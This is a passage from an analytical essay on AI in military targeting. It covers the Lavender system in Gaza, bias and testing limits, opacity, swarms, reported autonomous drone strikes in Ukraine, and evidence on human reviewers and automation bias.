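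These errors also harmed people who had not been marked. A tracking tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man came home, and the air force often bombed the house at night. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It later told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, that its AI tools had "minimised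 collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, whose slides show software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The two accounts of review could both be true, because directives may require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip. Outsiders cannot determine how often that happened without access to the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, makes the same point about access, though it concludes that the evidence suggests the tools did more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used the tools.

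Little of the later reporting concerns the error rate. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later podcast interview, Abraham says that for many months the only check on Lavender's output, apart from the estimate of civilian deaths, was confirming that the target was male. He also says the New York Times has confirmed the allowance of up to 20 civilians. In 2025, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli army database suggested at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians.

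That figure does not measure Lavender's accuracy. If every strike had killed one correctly identified militant and five bystanders, 83% of the dead would still have been civilians. The database also covers deaths that had nothing to do with Lavender.

Legal criticism of Lavender has grown sharper. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviews Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates the law of war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, the main problem was how many people the army was prepared to kill, and a more accurate Lavender would not have solved it. The number of civilians allowed per strike, the bombing of homes and the 20-second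 review were all human choices. Lavender is therefore good evidence that biased labels and a movable threshold can cause harm, but weaker evidence that human control prevents it.

### Research on bias in military systems

Few armies publish anything comparable to NIST's tests, so researchers have had to reason largely from civilian systems. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but much scarcer in military AI. It examined how ideas about men and women enter machine learning, both openly and unnoticed. The people who build a system choose its categories and features, and UNIDIR stresses that their society influences those choices.

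The Global Observatory, describing the institute's work, says recognition software might make men "hyper-visible" as targets whether or not they are fighters, and might also fail to recognise a woman of colour near a fortification as a human being. The Lavender account supports the first worry, since the last check on a target was whether he was male. The evidence for the second is weaker. Face recognition performs worse on women of colour, but the detectors in Li and colleagues' study, which only had to find a person, showed no significant average gap by skin tone.

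SIPRI has taken the legal analysis of bias furthest. Its 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, is based on an expert workshop and covers both autonomous weapons and decision support systems. In an accompanying article, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) argue that bias will appear in subtler ways than policy debates assume. They expect it to affect distinction, proportionality and, above all, precautions in attack.

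In the examples above, flagging herders as fighters is a failure of distinction, and undercounting children distorts the proportionality assessment. The rule on precautions applies earlier, when an army decides where to use the software. A commander can decide not to use it in the pastures if it does badly on herders, but only if somebody has tested it on them and told the commander the result.

### People are biased too

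Supporters of these systems can reply that soldiers have prejudices too, and that fear or grief may make them worse. B. made this argument about Lavender, saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The practice of treating men of a certain age as targets also shows that a human rule can spread bias across a whole campaign without software.

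Critics answer that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it, as Acheson (2025) argues in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*. Twenty officers working separately will have different prejudices, and one may spot a mistake that another would make, but copies of the same software all have the same biases. Drones running the same program likewise mistake the same decoy for a target.

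On the other hand, an army can measure software's bias much more easily than an officer's. It can run the software on thousands of test cases, compare the results by group, then retrain it and test again. Some face recognition companies have reduced the gaps in error rates between groups in roughly this way. But testers need to know the right answer for each case. A passport office knows whose photograph it holds, whereas an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter. Someone also has to act on the results, and by the officers' account, the army knew about Lavender's 10% error rate and accepted it.

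A human reviewer helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as the software. FAS warns that people often cannot correct face recognition errors, because the software is frequently better than they are and fails on the hardest cases. A reviewer who shares the software's assumptions, or sees only its score, will miss most of its errors. For example, an officer could find a wrongly marked rescue worker by comparing the list with the civil defence service's staff roll, but not by listening for a man's voice.

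## Can anyone know in advance what the weapon will strike?

A commander will know to keep a munition away from pastures only if someone has discovered that it mistakes herders for fighters. The argument's third premise is that nobody can foresee such failures well enough.

### What people mean by "unpredictable"

A weapon can be unpredictable for several reasons, which have different remedies. For example, the makers of a munition that attacks trucks of a certain shape on a certain road may not have tested it enough to know how often it mistakes a bus or a hay trailer for an army truck. More testing would then help.

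The software might also recognise that model of truck perfectly, and the munition could still kill the wrong people. Suppose a bridge collapses elsewhere and an aid convoy of the same trucks takes this road instead. The munition works as its makers intended, but in circumstances the commander did not foresee. Testing the software more would not have revealed the convoy. To prevent the strike, somebody would have had to watch the road or set the munition to stop searching sooner.

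Finally, the weapon may be opaque, meaning that nobody can explain why it produced a particular output. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes predictability, which is whether a system does what people expect, from understandability, which is whether it does so for reasons people can understand.

Understanding how a weapon works is not enough to foresee what it will strike. Anyone can understand a landmine, but the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it. A weapon's strikes can also be foreseeable when no one can explain how it works. Similarly, an email provider may forecast quite well how much spam its filter will catch next week without being able to explain why it blocked a given message.

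The answer also depends on what the commander has to predict. Tests might show that a weapon wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, which lets the commander estimate how many it will flag on a busy road but not which ones. A reliable total is enough for most engineering purposes, but the ICRC reads the law as requiring the user to be satisfied in advance about every strike that might follow.

### What a clean test can prove

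Even if the munition never attacks a civilian truck in 100 tests, its failure rate may not be zero, because a weapon that fails once in 1,000 encounters will usually make no mistakes in 100.

To find out how much the test does show, let *p* be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can then work out how high *p* would have to be for such a clean run to become unlikely, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

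(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests of that length would produce no failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
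|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

(For 10 trials the shortcut gives 30%, slightly too high, because it works only for small rates.)

An army that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the munition fails once during the trials, the number rises to about 4,700. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because on the road with 9,900 civilian vehicles, weapons that failed that often would flag about ten of them. To reduce the expected number to one, the army would need a rate of about 1 in 10,000, and about 30,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate it.

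Few armies could afford 30,000 test flights, so testers will be tempted to use recorded video or simulation. Video supplies many images cheaply, but they are rarely independent. If testers take 100 nearly identical images from each of 30 flights, they have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is nearly 10%. A simulator can generate millions of varied scenes, but the result depends on how closely its trucks, weather and sensors resemble real ones.

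### When the war differs from the trials

A more basic limit is that the bound, even when correctly calculated, applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 3,000 trials took place in clear weather, and the munition fails in one of every five encounters in fog. If a quarter of its encounters in the war happen in fog, it will fail in about 5% of all its encounters, which is fifty times the bound.

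Testers can add fog once they think of it, but to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog, they need 3,000 trials in fog without an error. Doing the same for every combination of five kinds of weather, four seasons and ten kinds of background would take 600,000 trials, or 3,000 for each of 200 combinations. Testers would need far fewer if performance changed gradually from one condition to the next, because results in light and heavy fog would then indicate what happens in between, but learned detectors are not guaranteed to behave this way.

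Nobody will think to test for some conditions. Suppose a certain striped tarpaulin makes the software identify any truck as a rocket launcher, and each test scene has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. The chance that 3,000 trials will never include it is 74%. If an aid agency then hands out thousands of these tarpaulins during a war, and families drive away with them tied over their furniture, the software will identify their trucks as rocket launchers.

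Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, calls such failures both inevitable and impossible to anticipate, so an army can be sure that some will occur without knowing which. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts failures found in testing with those that are not. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over.

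William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that the legal reviewer of a new weapon normally considers only the circumstances in which the military intends to use it. Tests must therefore reproduce the data and tasks the weapon will have in those circumstances. If the military later wants to use the weapon differently, it needs fresh legal advice. This limit is sensible, because a weapon for the open sea does not need 3,000 trials among striped tarpaulins.

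Boothby also wants testers to list every factor that can make an AI system perform badly, and to test for all of them. The list would include bias, hacking, corrupted software and misinterpretation of the task. They would also check whether the system reliably warns its operator when something goes wrong. A complete list seems unachievable for the systems Holland Michel describes, though testing against a long but incomplete list would still catch many failures.

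Software updates also make prediction harder. Maven's suppliers sometimes produced new models overnight, and strictly speaking, each new model has been through no trials. Engineers can quickly rerun old test images to check whether the new version has lost any abilities, but this doesn't show how it handles scenes absent from those images. An army can either keep the version it has tested as it grows out of date or switch to a better one that it knows less about.

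### Why opacity matters

Boothby asks whether good results in realistic trials are enough if nobody can explain them, since a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Shaya's radar network shows that this worry is realistic, because a test score alone would not have revealed how much the network relied on the ground around the vehicles.

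Opacity also makes it harder to choose limits for a weapon. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes software that flags an unarmed person as a threat because of a quirk in its training. If that software controls an autonomous weapon, its users may be unable to set limits that prevent the mistake, because they may not know what mistakes it could make or why.

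Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. Someone could in theory understand a system that is opaque in practice, but the user may lack the training, the model may have too many connections to examine, or the developers may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it. Nobody can understand a system that is opaque in principle, for example because nobody can say what its internal layers represent. Wood and Rebera consider virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets opaque in both ways.

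Experiments like Shaya's can still show that a network reached its answer for the wrong reason, even without a full explanation of how it works, but the experimenter has to suspect that reason first. Boothby expects explanations to improve, making opacity a matter of degree that testers might one day measure. Holland Michel recommended standard measures of predictability and understandability in 2020, according to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* acknowledged that it was unclear at the time how anyone could measure or enforce an appropriate level of either.

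Wood and Rebera are more optimistic than most writers on opacity. They argue that people with good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. An experienced officer might well refuse to use a munition in an unfamiliar town because something about the place seems wrong. Such judgement is a safeguard against unforeseen surroundings, but it helps less with a quirk of the software, because a striped tarpaulin that triggered the quirk would not look wrong to the officer.

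### Weapons that learn after launch

Most learned detectors stop learning before anyone uses them, so the same image always produces the same output. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) obscures this by treating real-time adaptation as a feature of machine-learning systems in general. A fixed detector can still surprise its users because the images it receives change.

A weapon that continued to learn during an attack would be much harder to predict. Suppose a munition adjusts its target profile after each strike, and its first three targets are army trucks leaving a quarry. It may start to treat leaving the quarry as a sign of being a military vehicle, and then attack the quarry's trucks. The commander can learn little about this from the trials before launch, because they tested the software before it changed.

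Investigators would have trouble too, because if a system can rewrite its own program while operating, Wood and Rebera note, nobody can be certain afterwards what code was running. The ICRC is more concerned about opaque weapons when they learn in this way, since they may apply force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee. An army can avoid the problem by switching off learning before launch, but the weapon then cannot adjust to an enemy's new camouflage until it gets an update.

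### Swarms

In a swarm, munitions share information and adjust to one another, so testing one munition does not show how the group will behave. For example, suppose twenty munitions pass over a civilian truck and the swarm may attack only if at least two of them classify it as military. Each has a 1% chance of scoring the truck above 0.9, the normal threshold, and a 10% chance of scoring it above 0.6. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more score it above 0.9 is about 1.7%.

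Now suppose the designers want the swarm to find more hidden vehicles, so they add a rule that once one munition has reported a target, the others may confirm it with a score of only 0.6. The chance that the swarm attacks the truck rises to about 16%, although no munition's recognition has changed. Only tests of the whole swarm would detect this problem, but real swarms may have dozens of such rules covering movement, communication and the division of targets, and the test results may depend on how many munitions the enemy has already shot down.

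Researchers call a group's behaviour emergent when it is not obvious from the rules its individual members follow. The ICRC argues that users could predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as probabilities that depend on the conditions they expect. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that such swarms, if they use machine learning, would probably be inherently unlawful. The ICRC also warns of unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. An army cannot properly test how its swarm will react to an enemy swarm whose software it has never seen.

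Artillery officers also rely on probabilities, though, so having only probabilities is not a strong objection. The objection is stronger if nobody knows the probabilities or if they change sharply with small changes in the conditions. The example above suggests that this can happen but does not show that every swarm behaves this way. A swarm whose members share only their positions, to avoid collisions, adds little uncertainty about what they will strike.

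### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), they were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators believed onboard software rather than a human pilot had chosen the final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

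Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings, which came from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. Before launch, an operator programmed the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, to fly to a specific petrol station. The drone could stay on course using stored images of the terrain. As it approached, it was meant to pick the final target itself from the kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise, which included propane tanks.

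The investigators had several reasons to think no pilot was involved. The Molniya drones they examined carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, they found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The data was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules, and said it does not sell them in Russia.

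This is good evidence that drones of this type could choose a target without a pilot, but weaker evidence of what this particular drone chose. All the forensic findings come from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed modules from two other drones that had not exploded, and Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) also says that the computer chips Ukraine analysed came from drones that did not explode. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that investigators also examined modules from the attack itself. The Ukrainian weekly ZN.UA says only that the drone was presumably heading for propane tanks.

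The drone never reached any tank. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware. Reports on the day differed. Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, quoted the regional governor as saying that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, and emergency services at that point counted two dead and nine injured. The group had about six drones, so the governor may have been describing a different one, or may not yet have known what happened.

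If the later account is right, the drone crashed on the way, as cruise missiles and human-piloted drones also can, so the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a target. The drone's image-based navigation may have contributed to the crash, but nobody has published evidence of that, and nobody knows whether a pilot would have cleared the building.

The operators could also foresee much of what might happen. They knew which petrol station the drone would fly to and what kind of object it would look for, and they could have worked out that a drone flying low past an apartment building might hit the building. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and propane tanks can explode. If the software had found a tank and the drone had struck it, as the operators wanted, the strike might have killed more people. The most important decision was to send the drone there, and humans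 made it.

The drone may not even count as an autonomous weapon. It does if its target was whichever tank the software found, but not if its target was the petrol station, since a person had already chosen the station and the software only picked the point of impact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the software selected the target, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the same is true of a gunner whose shell falls short, so the phrase does not identify what is new about the case.

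### The earlier test near Bakhmut

A Ukrainian test two years earlier left much more to the machine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ukrainian forces reportedly launched ten small drones in what their maker called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications links, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without a human deciding whom to strike.

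Almost everything known about the test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who described it to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes his account. The operators had no link to the drones and saw no video. Piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards, and the team concluded from this that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its rules prohibit leaving the last stage of an attack to AI.

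Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If an area holds only enemy soldiers who are still fighting, a weapon that attacks everything it detects there is quite predictable, even if it classifies targets poorly. The prediction depends on knowing who is in the area. The published accounts do not say how the team established that, or whether it considered wounded and surrendering soldiers.

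In Zaporizhzhia, the operators reportedly set a precise destination, but the drone crashed before it could complete its attack. Near Bakhmut, the drones reportedly worked, but people foresaw only that they would hit soldiers or vehicles somewhere in an area. The result is weak evidence of how well the drones recognised targets, because nobody has published what all ten hit. Even if each had struck a lawful target, ten successes in ten trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

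Both cases are also hard to check. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without data links may leave behind no operator logs or video. The investigators could read the Russian modules only because some drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the data. Without such data, an army may not learn why its own weapon struck a particular person, and so may be no better able to predict the next strike.

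### Is it like firing blind?

The ICRC's strongest claim about unpredictable weapons rests on the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which no commander can direct at a military objective. The ICRC reasons that users can direct a weapon only if they can foresee what it will strike. It calls using an autonomous weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if the weapon prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output. Such a weapon would be unlawful even if it happened to hit only soldiers, because its user, like someone shooting over a wall without looking, would not have aimed at them. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban such weapons outright.

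The strength of the argument depends on how strictly one reads "understanding, predicting or explaining". If every user must be able to explain each output, the ban would cover almost every learned detector, including one that had passed 30,000 realistic trials. Such a broad ban is hard to derive from a rule about directing attacks, because someone can direct a tool without being able to explain it. If the user only has to understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will strike, the argument is much more convincing, but the ban would then allow an opaque weapon in a place where its effects are foreseeable.

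Armies already use weapons whose effects they cannot predict exactly. Wind and small differences in the propellant scatter artillery shells around the point of aim, and a homing missile may follow a decoy or turn towards the wrong ship. One could object that if uncertainty made a weapon unlawful, these would be unlawful too. In an answer UNIDIR published along with the 2021 report, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that the ways in which autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

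Artillery is uncertain within narrower limits. Suppose a gun's shells scatter around the point of aim in the usual bell-shaped pattern, and half land within 50 metres of it. Then only about 1 in 500 lands more than 150 metres away. The commander can draw a circle of that radius on a map and find out who lives inside it. Range and wind change the size of the circle gradually, so test firings at some distances help predict the scatter at others. Where the shells land does not depend on how people or objects inside the circle look, such as whether a tarpaulin is striped.

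The limits on what a homing missile might hit are less exact, because they depend partly on what its seeker detects. But a missile that homes on radar emissions responds to a small number of measurable properties, so its operator can find out which other radars transmit similar pulses and whether any are nearby. The missile also usually searches a limited area for a short time. Nobody can draw up a similar list of the objects that a learned detector might mistake for its target.

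Holland Michel's answer is still too broad if it covers autonomous weapons in general. The Phalanx gun is autonomous, but because its target profile is simple, it fails more like a homing missile than like a learned detector. Even a weapon with an opaque detector has some firm limits on what it can strike. A munition with one warhead and an hour of fuel can strike at most once, within the distance it can fly. A device that keeps the munition inside a set area can reduce that range further, if the device works.

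A commander can therefore treat the whole search area like the circle on the artillery map. In a remote desert like the one Schmitt and Thurnher describe, there is nothing to hit but enemy tanks whose crews are ready to fight, so nobody needs to know how the software tells a tank from a rock. In that setting, the comparison with artillery answers the charge of blind firing.

The same test has a different result in a town. The area might contain twenty army trucks, 2,000 civilian vehicles and a school, so the commander could not lawfully shell all of it. The munition is acceptable there only if the software can be trusted not to strike the school or the civilian vehicles. To know that, the commander would need trials under the conditions in that town on that day, or good reason to believe that the conditions in earlier trials were similar enough.

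## Do people recognise targets better, and do they catch the machine's mistakes?

When a commander cannot trust a munition's software to spare a school, the obvious remedy is to have a person choose the targets, or at least check the software's choices. This depends on the argument's fourth premise, that people can supply what machines lack. People could do so by recognising targets more accurately than software does. Even if they were no more accurate overall, they might still catch many of the software's mistakes if their own mistakes were different.

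### How people misidentify targets

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter, even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correct data on it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation credited Aegis only with recording that the aircraft was climbing and had sent a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and had sent a military one.

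The US forces who carried out the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 had much more time. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was helping the Islamic State, and thought the water containers he loaded were explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though the inspector general said this was easy to miss.

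Several observers can share the same mistaken expectation. Ramos, the former Ranger officer, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into it, radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. The shots wounded two people on his own side. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

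Larry Lewis has spent more than twenty years analysing civilian casualties and friendly fire. In *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report from the US research organisation CNA, Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four.

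The figure of one half is a share of casualties, so it does not measure how often soldiers misidentify targets. Calculating that rate would require the total number of decisions to fire, which Lewis does not give. If troops fired on civilians by mistake 100 times, that would be 1% of 10,000 decisions but 10% of 1,000.

Civilian harm can also fall without any new machine. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before an operation and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and air strikes less often. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year of the changes that commanders made in this period. Lewis attributes the fall to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

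### The case that machines could do better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cites human failures like these to argue that machines could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he expects such machines to wrongly attack fewer people, though not to be perfect.

Much of the argument concerns self-preservation. A soldier who waits to be sure may die, so soldiers sometimes fire while still in doubt. A robot can wait, move closer or let the other side shoot first, because an army can accept losing it. It feels no fear or anger and doesn't seek revenge. It might also combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. Arkin also thinks a robot could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit what they see into the story they expect, and gives the *Vincennes*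 as an example.

The attack on the girls cutting grass supports the point about self-preservation, since a machine on that hillside could have kept watching. But the benefit comes from keeping the army's own people out of danger, and a remotely piloted drone can do that without letting software choose the targets. Even this may not be enough, because the drone crew in the Kabul strike made a mistake although they were in no danger.

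Software can also acquire something like an expectation. Removing fear does nothing about a network that has come to associate mud with army trucks.

Other writers defend autonomous weapons on related grounds. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, including the claim that they can never comply with the law without human understanding and compassion. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that they can make the use of force more ethical, but he assumes responsible design, control measures and experienced operators who know the law. Some of the benefit he expects may therefore come from the operators.

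### What a fair comparison would need

There is little public evidence on whether people or machines recognise targets better. The best-known comparison, between Maven and human analysts, is too poorly documented to settle the question.

A fair test would show soldiers and software the same scenes, for which the correct answers are known, and give both as much time as they would have in war. It would count false alarms as well as misses, and report separately on the civilians most at risk, such as herders with rifles. Testing rested volunteers in an office would overstate human accuracy, as clear weather would the software's. The test should also include soldiers who use the software as an aid, because an army that can build a weapon to select targets can often have a person check its selections instead of letting it act alone.

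Lewis proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit something they should not have in actual operations. If autonomous weapons did so less often, Lewis adds, using them might count as a feasible precaution under Article 57. This is the right outcome to measure, but the comparison could be misleading if armies used the two kinds of weapon in different places.

Suppose people hit the wrong target in 1% of strikes in the desert and 10% in towns, while machines do so in 2% and 20%. If 90 of the machines' 100 strikes are in the desert and 90 of the people's 100 are in towns, the machines' overall error rate is 3.8% and the people's is 9.1%. The machines appear to be more than twice as good, although they are twice as likely to hit the wrong target in each setting.

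### How people respond to a machine's advice

People could be useful as reviewers even if they were worse than software at finding targets. But a reviewer usually looks at a target after the software has marked it, which can affect their judgement.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead a reviewer to approve a target that the software has wrongly flagged, or to overlook a danger because the software raised no alert. People sometimes make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example.

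Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

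In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether this adviser had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right. In the other rounds, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

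Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often if the adviser had completed its testing. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched in about 20% of the rounds with AI advice, those with a moderate amount in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

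Switching was often the right choice because the advice was often correct. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment is better evidence of how experience changes people's reliance on AI than of how often trained staff would approve a wrong target.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to answering that question in May 2025, when they ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

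Across all rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, the cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They had not yet served as officers or reviewed targets in a war.

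Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This is weak evidence that participants distrusted AI, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. The 45% therefore appears to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

Real reviewers may do worse than the cadets, because everyone in these experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees a box labelled "tank" before looking at the vehicle has no answer of their own to defend.

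Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the earlier example where half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, 100 of the weapon's 4,850 reports were false. A reviewer who approved every report would be right 98% of the time and would have little reason to keep checking closely.

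### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, although human operators were supervising the system both times.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly, and it lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on the jet.

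The British investigation found that the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on identifying false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA, a US early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched those reports to its own radar tracks and listed the jets as unknown. It then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without examining the track information. A few seconds later, the system fired by itself and killed the pilot.

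The operator was in control but had not been monitoring the available information. It included reports that the jets were friendly, which could have prevented the strike. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice made matters worse by favouring the automated settings.

Coalition flights also far outnumbered missile targets. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles during the campaign, against 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about 1 in 20,000 flights, but friendly aircraft were two of the about eleven things that Patriot fired at.

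A similar accident happened on 22 December 2024, while the Houthis were attacking a US carrier group in the Red Sea. The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They shot down the jet, and its two aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another jet.

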